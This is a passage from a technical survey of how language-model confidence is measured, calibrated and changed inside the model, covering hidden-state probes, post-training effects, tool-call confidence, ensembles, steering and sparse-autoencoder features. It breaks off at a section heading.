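- **GRPO**, a form of reinforcement learning, samples several answers and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely.
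- **DPO**, a form of preference training, takes pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other.

For tasks with fixed labels, the confidence score was the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all the labels. For open questions, the model was asked whether its answer was correct, and the score was the probability of "Yes" divided by the total probability of "Yes" and "No".

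| Qwen3-4B, average of seven tasks | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

SFT improved both ranking and calibration. The training data covered all seven tasks and included the question of whether an answer was correct, so SFT taught the model when to reply "Yes" on questions much like the test questions, which is close to fitting a probe.

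The evidence that reinforcement learning makes confidence less reliable is weaker. Xie and colleagues write that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", yet average ECE fell under both. They attribute this to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy when a model is overconfident. But on TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.191 under GRPO and 0.172 under DPO, while accuracy hardly moved from 54.2%, reaching 54.4% under GRPO and 53.3% under DPO. The developer had also already trained the starting model with GRPO, so the experiment doesn't show what reinforcement learning does to a model that has had none.

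On GSM8K, DPO improved ECE from 0.069 to 0.047 but lowered AUROC from 0.773 to 0.629, so the two measures need to be reported separately.

Xie and colleagues give a plausible explanation of why reinforcement learning would cause overconfidence. Reinforcement learning weights each update by the answer's advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the expected reward. An answer with even a slight advantage can therefore gain probability at every update until it is nearly certain. The starting model's confidence clustered near 0 and 1, which made it hard to use. In one test, a system looked up a TriviaQA question whenever confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it looked up from 25% to only 31% with the starting model, but from 2% to 84% after supervised fine-tuning.

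Confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the assistant's message or the user's and asked the model whether it was correct, repeating this for all four options of each question. When the answer was in the assistant's message, P(True) was 16 percentage points higher on average and its ECE was 0.098 higher. Confidence stated in words was 27 points higher. The question and answer were identical in both conditions, so knowledge of the subject can't explain the difference. Presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence score may therefore improve calibration, but the gain is uneven. For the smaller Qwen3 model, this lowered the ECE of P(True) by only 0.002.

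### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before answering, and confidence can mean different things at different points in it. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems in three ways: SFT on a stronger model's correct solutions, reinforcement learning, and on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the stronger model's token probabilities on them.

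Li, Du and colleagues compute a confidence score at each position by averaging $-\log p$ over the $k$ most likely next tokens. The score is high when one token dominates, because the other top tokens then have tiny probabilities. It isn't a probability, so their results concern ranking and selection, although they use the term "calibration".

| Average of four mathematics benchmarks | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, majority vote | Accuracy, vote among most confident 10% |
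|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The first column shows how well confidence at the end of the prompt predicts whether the model's majority answer will be right. After reinforcement learning, AUROC was well below chance, so the model tended to be more confident on the problems it failed. On MATH500, the largest of the benchmarks, it was 0.255. Reversing the score would give a useful 0.745, but you would need labelled examples to know to reverse it.

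Dropping low-confidence attempts during reasoning helped all three trained models, and the gains on the hardest problems were clearest after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Cutting the SFT model's token budget to 30% raised its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, from 19% to 27%. Voting only among the most confident completed solutions raised the reinforcement-learning model's accuracy by more than five points but lowered that of the other two by about as much. In the reinforcement-learning model, confidence was uninformative early in a solution and reliable later. In the distilled model, it was useful early, but later wrong solutions could have higher confidence than right ones. Averaging confidence over a whole solution therefore combines the useful parts with uninformative or misleading ones.

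### Predicting whether code will work before the model writes it

A probe can also predict correctness before the model generates anything. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) used 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark with unit tests for each task. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 passed the tests on its first attempt for 178 of them. Di Cicco trained a linear probe to predict which attempts would pass from the hidden state at the last token of each prompt.

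Over 50 random splits, each using 80% of the tasks for training and the rest for testing, the probe reached an average AUROC of 0.881. Di Cicco chose the layer and regularisation strength using only the training set in each split, so the test tasks didn't influence those choices. The reported margin of ±0.008 applies to the average over repeated splits of the same tasks. For a fresh sample of 444 tasks, a standard approximation gives a margin of about ±0.035.

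Part of the score could simply reflect the length of the prompt. Length alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657, and more flexible models given only the length did no better. To remove its effect, Di Cicco fitted a straight line to each of the 2,560 dimensions of the hidden state as a function of the number of prompt tokens, $n$, and kept the remainder:

$$\tilde h_j = h_j - (a_j + b_j n)$$

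The constants $a_j$ and $b_j$ came only from the training tasks. A probe on the adjusted vectors still scored 0.842, so the linear effect of length accounts for little of the result.

Length is only a rough stand-in for difficulty, though. LiveCodeBench sorts its tasks into easy, medium and hard, and Di Cicco didn't test how well those labels alone would predict success. A probe could score well by detecting hard types of problem, without carrying information about how this model will do on a particular task. Some attempts may also have failed because the solution needed more than the 1,024 tokens allowed.

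*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applied this stricter kind of control to another task. Its baselines included each question's category, and the share of correct answers ranged from 19.5% to 62.2% across categories. The hidden state predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best prompt-based baseline over all items, but 2.5 points less accurately on the obscure ones. Both differences were within the noise between test folds. The paper suggests that this is because correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, which a model need not represent, whereas a refusal is the model's own decision and must be encoded somewhere. The result shows how much a difficulty control can matter, but it doesn't refute Di Cicco's, since code is a different task.

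Di Cicco measured only ranking, not calibration. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in most layers, probes on hidden states recorded after a solution had lower calibration error than probes on states recorded before it.

### Confidence in tool calls

When a language model can delete files or make purchases, a confidence score can be used to decide whether a command should run. Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, built "model-internal confidence estimators" (MICE) for such tool calls. They start from the idea that a call that forms gradually over the later layers deserves more trust than one that changes abruptly in the last few, even if the final probabilities are the same.

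The method has four steps:

1. The model writes its tool call in the usual way.
2. At every earlier layer, the system multiplies the hidden states by the matrix that the model normally uses only after its last layer. Taking the top token at each position gives a preliminary version of the call.
3. A separate language model scores how similar each preliminary version is to the final call.
4. A small classifier takes these similarities and the output confidence, and estimates the probability that the call is correct.

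Subramani and colleagues trained the classifier on 1,500 examples covering 50 tools and tested it on 750 more, counting a call as correct only if it exactly matched the reference. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE that replaces bins with a moving average. For comparison, they recalibrated output confidence on the same training examples, without information from earlier layers.

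| Smoothed ECE | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output confidence | 0.184 | 0.229 | 0.312 |
| Recalibrated output confidence | 0.039 | 0.032 | 0.027 |
| MICE, logistic regression | 0.037 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| MICE, random forest | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.041 |

MICE and the recalibrated score are both far better calibrated than raw confidence. Nearly all of MICE's improvement comes from having labelled examples rather than from the intermediate layers.

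Information from the layers helps in deciding which calls to run. Subramani and colleagues gave each correct call a value of 1, each wrong call a value of $-c$, and each withheld call a value of 0. Running a call is then worthwhile when its probability of being correct exceeds $c/(1+c)$, which is 0.9 when $c$ is 9. When $c$ was small, almost any policy did about equally well, since running nearly everything is close to optimal. When $c$ was larger, the random-forest version of MICE gained more than the recalibrated scores did, probably because recalibration gives the same probability to any two calls with the same output confidence, while MICE can separate them if they developed differently across the layers.

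### What hidden states add to output confidence

The evidence that hidden states hold information missing from output confidence depends heavily on which confidence measure is used for comparison. Stated confidence is a weak baseline. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe on a forecasting model had an ECE of 0.044, against 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. Forecasts that the model put at 93% came true 70% of the time. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) also found that a probe beat stated confidence on both ECE and AUROC.

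Internal probes have less of an advantage over output confidence when it is also fitted to labelled answers. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared the two before and after Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from scores to probabilities. Before scaling, the probes matched or beat the output-based signals. Afterwards, the output-based signals generally had lower ECE, although a linear probe still had the best Brier score.

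*The Origins of Stochasticity* compared 21 uncertainty methods and got the best overall results from two output-based methods that measure agreement among sampled answers. A probe that outperforms the probability of a single answer may therefore have outperformed only a weak baseline.

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a stronger baseline from the text of the prompt and answer, token probabilities, agreement among samples and stated confidence. They then added hidden states and measured the gain in AUROC for detecting errors, using cybersecurity questions and two models.

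| Gain in AUROC from adding hidden states | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling catalogue identifiers | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice | 0.029 | 0.060 |

Three of these gains are small, and the largest fell to 0.039 when the baseline also included the full text of the response. The recall task left little room for improvement, because the identifier string alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen. The task is also narrower than general error detection, because an answer counted as wrong only if it contained an identifier missing from the catalogue. A real identifier for the wrong weakness was not counted as an error. The same identifier could appear in both training and test data, so a classifier could memorise common invented identifiers.

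Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, measured how much a probe's signal overlaps with output confidence in next-token prediction. The probe predicted the model's loss on each token. Carmichael then removed the part of both the prediction and the loss explained by output confidence and the length of the hidden-state vector, and correlated the remainders. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the rank correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289, and to 0.211 after also accounting for token entropy. Across 14 models, the main control removed 60% of the correlation on average (range 44% to 76%). Such a probe therefore mostly captures information already in output confidence. In many models a real signal remains, but it concerns how surprising the next token is, and a true answer can contain surprising tokens.

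In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared ways of obtaining the same information on five factual question sets. They used reinforcement learning to train a model to state its confidence $p$, with a reward of $2p - p^2$ for a right answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is $a$, the expected reward is $2ap - p^2$, which is largest when the model states $p = a$.

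| | ECE | Wrong answers with confidence above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.357 | 88.5% |
| P(True) | 0.340 | 39.7% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.185 | 69.4% |
| Temperature chosen per input | 0.166 | 53.4% |
| Trained stated confidence | 0.036 | 3.2% |

P(True) more than halved the share of confident errors but left ECE almost unchanged. Temperature scaling reduced ECE substantially but had little effect on the share of confident errors. The last column is easy to misread because a method could reach 0% by never giving a confidence above 0.5, and because most of the untrained model's answers were wrong anyway.

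Guo, Gu and colleagues separately tested a hidden-state probe as a detector of wrong answers. Overall, 73% of the answers were wrong. The probe flagged 70% of the answers, and 89% of those were wrong. A classifier using surface features of the output flagged 93%, and 75% of those were wrong, so it did little better than flagging everything. They didn't report the probe's ECE, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the probe was better calibrated than P(True) or the trained scores.

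Training the model to state its confidence left the geometry of its hidden states almost unchanged. Guo, Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that the information was already there and training taught the model to express it. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) also supports this view. Linear probes could predict both a model's accuracy and its stated confidence, but along orthogonal directions, which the paper interprets as separate representations. But two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to orthogonal, so this is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than it may seem.

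All of these probe results are correlations. They show that a probe trained on labeled answers can predict correctness from the hidden states, but the model may not use that information. Steering experiments can test whether it does by changing the hidden states and observing the effect. The probe results also don't establish what the probe has detected, because a question's topic, difficulty and format often predict errors as well as a representation of doubt would.

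### Calibration over the course of training

A signal present early in training may disappear by the end. Carmichael studied Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data with the same recipe. Three runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads ended with a correlation of about 0.10 after controlling for output confidence, which is no more than a badly trained probe might give. Six other configurations ended between 0.21 and 0.38. Two models of equal width both had the signal at the earliest checkpoint measured, but one of them later lost it even as its predictions kept improving. Carmichael concludes that the architecture determines whether training preserves the signal. The pattern is clear within Pythia, but other families lost the signal at other sizes, so the number of layers and heads can't be the whole explanation.

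Calibration can also change during training. Durai (2025), in *Phases of Uncertainty*, tracked GPT-2 models trained with several random seeds. Their early predictions were cautious and fairly well calibrated. In later phases, confidence rose while calibration got worse, especially under distribution shift. Durai argues that the final checkpoint isn't always the best one to deploy.

This decline isn't inevitable. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, tested 45 public base-model checkpoints on recent web text. They fitted corrections that used only the model's predicted probabilities, not the text, and measured how much these lowered log loss on other passages. If the predictions are calibrated, such a correction can't lower the expected loss. The reductions were below 0.34% of the loss, though a small reduction may also mean that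 the correction was too simple to capture the miscalibration. Expected calibration error (ECE) for the top token was between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points across 23 Pythia and Qwen models.

### How disagreement between models scales

The main subject of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues is what an ensemble's disagreement can reveal. They define spread as the loss that pooling saves. With $S$ members $q_1, \ldots, q_S$ and log loss $L$,

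$$\text{spread} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} L(q_s) - L(q_{\text{pool}})$$

where the pool averages the members' log probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose one member gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2. The pool gives 0.5. Whichever answer turns out to be right, the members' average loss is 0.916 and the pool's is 0.693, so the spread is 0.223. The entropy-based formula for spread gave similar trends.

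Across public models and small models trained for the study, spread fell slowly with the number of parameters $N$, roughly as $N^{-\gamma}$ with $\gamma$ between 0.08 and 0.20. A model ten times larger therefore has 17% to 37% less spread. Spread was higher on specialised text such as chess games, folk tunes and formal proofs, but it also shrank with model size on those texts.

Disagreement among ensemble members reveals only part of a model's reducible loss, which is the loss above the minimum set by the randomness of text. Pooling the members' predictions removes that part, and the rest comes from errors the members share. In the Delphi family, pooling removed 9% of the reducible loss at 447 million parameters and 14% at 9.7 billion, because the loss from shared errors fell faster with size than the loss that pooling removes. These percentages use a high estimate of the unavoidable loss,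 and a lower estimate would make them smaller.

Spread did better as a ranking signal than those shares might suggest. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated the reducible loss in each context by comparing a model's predictions with those of a fixed reference model, usually a larger one. Among the larger public models, spread predicted this estimate better than token entropy or a hidden-state probe did. They studied only next-token predictions and didn't test whether spread predicts that an answer is wrong or can be turned into a calibrated probability of error.

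Cheap ensembles lose much of the spread. When members shared the first part of their training and then separated, the fraction of spread lost was about

$$0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

where $b/T$ is the shared fraction of training. Separating halfway loses 63% of the spread, and separating with a tenth of training left loses about 82%. Ensembles that trained only small adapters, starting from a checkpoint late in training, had two to four times less spread again than full copies that continued from the same checkpoint. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues cite another study that found good diversity and calibration in adapter ensembles for classification, but it compared them with fine-tuned copies of a single pretrained model, which share most of their training as well. Close agreement among the members of an adapter ensemble is therefore weak evidence that the underlying model is right.

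## Experiments that change the confidence signal inside the model

Interventions on hidden states can test whether a model uses the information a probe finds there. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, applied probes and interventions to the same text. They showed Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, a trivia question and its earlier answer, and asked it to rate its confidence in that answer.

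Probes could predict both whether the answer was correct and what confidence rating the model would give from hidden states at many token positions, but steering changed the rating at only a few of them. At the newline right after the answer, a high-confidence vector raised the rating and a low-confidence vector lowered it. One token later, steering had no effect, although a probe still worked there.

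The researchers also replaced the hidden state at the newline in a high-confidence question with the one from a low-confidence question. The confidence rating fell, although the text stayed the same. Swaps between two high-confidence questions caused much less disruption, so the state at the newline seems to carry confidence as well as the content of the answer. It also carries more information about the ratings than output confidence does. The state explained 38% of the variance in the ratings, while six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10%.

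These experiments concern only stated confidence. A signal that also controls whether the model answers at all would matter more in practice.

### Steering a model towards answering or abstaining

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied the choice between answering and abstaining. They took hard factual questions from a dataset called SimpleQA and added three wrong options to each. One question asks who received a certain engineering award in 2010, and its wrong options are two other people and "Golden Gate". The experiment had four phases:

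1. The model answers 1,000 questions and cannot abstain. The researchers record its output confidence, after fitting a temperature on 1,000 other questions.
2. The same questions come with a fifth option, which is to abstain. The prompt warns that some questions may have no correct option, although all of them do.
3. The researchers steer the hidden states while the model chooses among the five options.
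4. The prompt tells the model to abstain if its confidence is below a threshold, which varies from 0% to 100%.

The researchers ran phases 1, 2 and 4 on four models. They ran phase 3, which requires access to hidden states, only on Gemma 3 27B.

In phase 2, OpenAI's GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. It was right on 69.1% of those it answered, against 63.7% when it had to answer them all. The researchers modelled its choices with a logistic regression:

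$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C \cdot \text{confidence} + \beta_D \cdot \text{difficulty})$$

Confidence comes from phase 1, before the model could abstain. Difficulty is GPT-4o's accuracy on the question over 20 runs with the options in different orders. With confidence as the only predictor, $\beta_C$ was −4.87, so a 0.1 rise in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points near the midpoint of the curve. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%.

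The standardised effect of confidence on abstention was about ten times that of difficulty, the question's topic and wording, or how easily a search could find relevant text on Wikipedia. The regression still left most of the variation in abstention unexplained. Its pseudo-$R^2$ was 0.106, where 0 means it predicts no better than the overall abstention rate.

Phase 3 tested whether changing the signal changes the choice. On a separate set of questions, the researchers computed the margin between Gemma's best answer and the option to abstain:

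$$m = \max_{i \in \{1,\ldots,4\}} C_i - C_{\text{abstain}}$$

where $C_i$ is the calibrated probability of option $i$. They kept only questions that Gemma answered correctly, so the vector would not simply point from wrong answers to right ones. From the 75 with the highest margins and the 75 with the lowest, they chose 25 each, balanced so that no option number dominated. The steering vector is the difference between the two groups' average hidden states at the last token of the prompt, and the researchers added it at one layer at a time:

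$$v = \bar h_{\text{high}} - \bar h_{\text{low}}, \qquad \tilde h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell)} + \alpha\, v^{(\ell)}$$

They scaled $v$ to 3% of the typical length of the hidden state and varied $\alpha$ from −2 to 2, with negative values for low-confidence steering. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of 500 new questions. The abstention rate, averaged over layers 30 to 40, fell from 66.5% under the strongest low-confidence steering to 7.0% under the strongest high-confidence steering.

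The researchers then used a mediation analysis to test whether the vector had this effect by changing the model's confidence or by changing the rule that turns confidence into a choice. The first mediator was the change in the margin $m$. The second was the change in the chance of abstaining at a fixed level of confidence, which they estimated from curves fitted with and without steering. The effect through each mediator is the product of two coefficients, one for steering's effect on the mediator and one for the mediator's effect on abstention.

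| Path from steering to abstention | Effect on log-odds | Relative to total |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the margin | −0.55 | 67.1% |
| Change in the decision rule | −0.22 | 26.2% |
| Direct effect | −0.32 | 39% |
| Total | −0.82 | 100% |

The paths add up to more than the total because the regression is logistic, so 67% is not a share of a fixed whole. A more basic problem is that Gemma always chose its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when $m$ was negative. Any steering that changes its choice must therefore change $m$, and the analysis can't separate confidence in an answer from a tendency to pick option 5.

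The steering vector has the same ambiguity. In the low-confidence group, the chosen answer had an average probability of 0.29 and abstaining had 0.27, compared with 0.64 and 0.12 in the high-confidence group. The vector therefore points from near-abstentions to clear answers, as well as from low confidence to high. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues deliberately took it from a task that offered abstention, because a steering vector usually works best in the setting it comes from. Phase 3 is strong evidence that a direction in the hidden states controls abstention in this model, but weaker evidence that the direction represents confidence.

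In phase 4, GPT-4o's phase 1 confidence and the instructed threshold had similar effects on abstention. But the model followed the instruction only loosely. With a confidence of 80% and a threshold of about 46%, it should have answered, but it was equally likely to abstain. Gemma rarely abstained under the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used one that worked.

### Commitment and correctness

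Stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models, even after accounting for output confidence, but it was worse than output confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran (2026) investigated this mismatch in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. In his experiments, a model answers a question and rates its confidence before abstaining is mentioned. A later prompt shows the model its answer and asks whether to give that answer to a user or say "I don't know".

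For each confidence measure, Kumaran subtracted the AUROC for predicting correctness from the AUROC for predicting abstention. In four models without step-by-step reasoning, each tested on two datasets, the difference was 0.05 to 0.26 for confidence stated in words. For output confidence, it was near zero or negative in seven of the eight cases. Stated confidence also predicted abstention better than correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of reasoning model and dataset.

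This difference alone doesn't show that stated confidence measures something other than correctness. If stated confidence were a noisy estimate of correctness, and the model abstained whenever the estimate fell below a threshold, it would predict abstention perfectly and correctness less well. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that a linear regression could predict from output confidence, the best available measure of correctness. He expected the remainder to predict neither outcome if it was only noise. The remainder predicted abstention with a median AUROC of 0.64 and correctness with a median of 0.49, about chance.

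So something unrelated to whether the answer is right links stated confidence to the later decision about whether to abstain. Kumaran interprets it as readiness to commit to the answer. But a mistaken estimate of correctness could produce the same pattern if it influenced both stated confidence and the decision, because its errors would then predict abstention without predicting correctness.

The hidden states of Gemma 4 31B also predicted whether the model would abstain better than they predicted whether its answer was correct. Kumaran trained a probe for each on the state immediately after the answer, before the prompt about abstaining appeared. The probe for abstention reached an AUROC of 0.94, and the probe for correctness reached 0.66. At the last token of the question, before the answer options appeared, the figures were only 0.68 and 0.53. Some gap is expected because abstaining is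 the model's own decision.

The two probes' weight vectors were nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity −0.01), but in a space with this many dimensions, that is weaker evidence of separate signals than the gap in AUROC.

Kumaran then steered Gemma 4 with vectors from the first part of the experiment. That part involved no abstention, so these vectors avoid the main weakness of the earlier one. He built one vector from the contrast between answers with high and low stated confidence, and the other from the contrast between answers with high and low output confidence. The two overlapped (cosine similarities of 0.35 to 0.48 in the relevant layers), so he removed the shared part from each.

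Both remainders changed how often Gemma 4 abstained. Steering toward low confidence with the stated-confidence remainder made it abstain more often. Steering toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering. The test covers only Gemma 4. In Gemma 3, the two vectors were too similar to separate cleanly, with a cosine similarity of about 0.80.

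### Separating uncertainty from error with sparse autoencoders

A steering vector changes many things in a hidden state at once. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that people train separately from the model, allows more selective changes. It rewrites a hidden state $h$ as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$f = \phi\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\bigr), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} f + b$$

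Each entry of $f$ measures how active one feature is, and $\phi$ sets most entries to zero. Training rewards reconstructions $\hat h$ that are close to $h$ and use few features. The features often correspond to concepts people can recognise.

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, applied published autoencoders to Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They sorted MMLU questions by whether the model was right and by the entropy of its probabilities over the four options. They counted the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain, and dropped the middle half.

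They then made two comparisons for every feature. They compared uncertain right answers with confident right answers to find features associated with uncertainty, and confident wrong answers with confident right answers to find features associated with error. Some features passed only one test, and others, which the paper calls confounded, passed both.

To suppress a feature, the researchers set its entry in $f$ to zero, decoded the result and added the change in the reconstruction to the original hidden state. This preserved any part of the hidden state that the autoencoder had failed to capture.

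| Features in Llama-3.1-8B | Number | Effect of suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 700 | Accuracy falls by up to 10.2 points for a single feature |
| Incorrectness only | 255 | Almost none, on average |
| Both (confounded) | 102 | A selected 55 raise accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and cut entropy from 0.824 to 0.205 |

The 55 confounded features were those that, when suppressed one at a time, lowered entropy without lowering accuracy. Patel and colleagues selected them on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. Random features that passed the same screening had almost no effect. Suppressing the same 55 features also brought gains of under one point on two other multiple-choice datasets. In Gemma, the gain on MMLU was only 0.2 points, or about 14 of 7,000 questions.

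Lower entropy did not by itself mean better answers. When Patel and colleagues selected confounded features only for reducing entropy, suppressing them cut entropy by about the same amount but lowered accuracy by 10.8 points.

Even after the successful intervention, Llama is overconfident by at least 18 percentage points. The largest probability in a distribution with entropy $H$ is at least $e^{-H}$, so Llama's average entropy of 0.205 implies an average confidence of at least 81%. Its accuracy was 63%.

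The evidence that the model contains features that track its errors but have no effect on its output is weak. These incorrectness-only features predicted correctness barely better than chance. The researchers tested thousands of features at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these features may reflect chance differences, and such features would also have no effect on the output. Which features count as incorrectness-only also depends on the threshold between confident and uncertain. When the researchers divided the questions at the median entropy instead, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness-only features stayed in that group, and most of the others were reclassified as confounded.

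*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested whether 24,576 features in one layer of GPT-2 Small correlated with correctness. After a strict correction for multiple tests, 307 did, with no correlation stronger than 0.238. The paper concludes that confidence is spread over many features. If so, suppressing one feature at a time could miss a signal that the model uses.

The confounded features were more informative. Three of them in a single layer of Llama predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.787, but output entropy did slightly better, at 0.805.

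### How a model can change its confidence but keep its answer

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a mechanism that changes confidence with little effect on the answer. It relies on entropy neurons in the last feed-forward layer. These neurons have large output weights but little direct effect on any logit, because they write in directions that the final matrix maps almost to zero. GPT-2 Small has only about a dozen such directions out of 768.

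Entropy neurons act through the normalisation step just before that matrix, which divides the hidden state by the standard deviation of its entries. Suppose a neuron adds a vector $u$ in one of these directions, and $u$ is uncorrelated with the rest of the hidden state, $h$. The standard deviation rises, and every logit shrinks by roughly the same factor:

$$z'_v \approx \frac{z_v}{T}, \qquad T = \sqrt{1 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{\mathrm{Var}(h)}}$$

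The effect is temperature scaling inside the model. If $u$ doubles the variance, the temperature $T$ is about 1.41. With only one alternative token, a top token's probability then falls from 0.98 to about 0.94, but it remains the top choice.

To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues fixed individual neurons at their average activation, once letting the normalisation adjust and once holding its divisor constant. Holding the divisor constant removed much of the effect on the model's loss for six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They also found entropy neurons in several other model families, in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

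They also identified token-frequency neurons, which move the model's prediction towards or away from the overall frequency of each token in ordinary text. These frequencies are a reasonable fallback when the context is little help. One such neuron in Pythia 410M lowers confidence by making rare tokens more likely. Because the model predicts common tokens too often on average, this moves its predictions closer to the true frequencies.

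Models become very confident about the next token when a passage repeats earlier text, and entropy neurons help limit that confidence. When Stolfo and colleagues kept one entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small from rising above its usual activation in such passages, the model's entropy fell by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. Log loss rewards this tradeoff, so entropy neurons may be part of how pretraining produces calibrated token probabilities. The experiments tested next-token prediction, not whether whole answers are true.

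### Familiar names and confident mistakes

Other researchers have looked for the mechanism that controls whether a model answers a factual question. *Do I Know This Entity?* used sparse autoencoders to find directions that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing. Steering along these directions could make the model refuse to answer questions about known entities or invent details about unknown ones.

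In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a more detailed circuit in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. A familiar name activates "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and allow the model to answer. The model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologises and declines when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name.

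When the researchers activated the known-entity features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed the corresponding features for Jordan, it sometimes gave replies that suggested uncertainty. The circuit is probably incomplete, because the interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

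The same circuit can also lead the model to give a false answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Some known-entity features were weakly active, and when the researchers strongly suppressed them, the model declined to answer. Recognising Karpathy's name had helped to switch off the default refusal without supplying the title of a paper he had written.

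The steering results for Gemma 3 also show that a signal that affects behaviour may be a poor guide to correctness. Between the strongest low-confidence steering and the strongest high-confidence steering, the share of questions Gemma answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, while accuracy on those answers fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. These figures imply that the additional answers were right about 51% of the time, only slightly less often than the answers Gemma gave under low-confidence steering. Probes at the token where the steering took place predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59.

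Changing the confidence signal inside a model shows how the signal affects behaviour, but doesn't measure its calibration. Measuring calibration requires labelled answers from the unsteered model. Calibration can also fail under distribution shift, even if the mechanism inside the model stays the same.

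## Probes tested on new datasets, tasks and response formats

A probe learns how hidden states differ between right and wrong answers in its training data. The difference may take another form on other questions, and early probes often failed for this reason. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) reproduced the failure in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, using Llama 2 7B Chat and TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions. Their linear probe separated true answers from false ones with 82% accuracy on held-out TruthfulQA questions. Its average accuracy on eight other datasets was 54%, where guessing would give 50%.

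Asking the model whether an answer was correct gave 63% in both settings. Fine-tuning the whole model to judge answers gave 80% on TruthfulQA and 57% elsewhere. The fine-tuned model was far more flexible than the linear probe but failed in much the same way, which suggests that the probe's failure was due more to the narrow training set than to its linear form.

Liu and colleagues therefore widened the training set. They assembled 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task and kept three kinds for testing: sentence completion, short factual questions and summarisation. A probe trained on the remaining datasets reached about 70% accuracy on the held-out tasks, 14 percentage points better than the single-dataset probe. The variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples, and an average of ten examples per dataset was enough for good performance.

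The paper takes this as support for a single direction that separates true from false across tasks. But many of the false answers were written by GPT-4 or were wrong options picked at random, so the probe mostly classified text that the model hadn't written. Detecting the model's own mistakes is harder, because a model that has learned a falsehood may process it much like a truth.

### Which features survive a change of task

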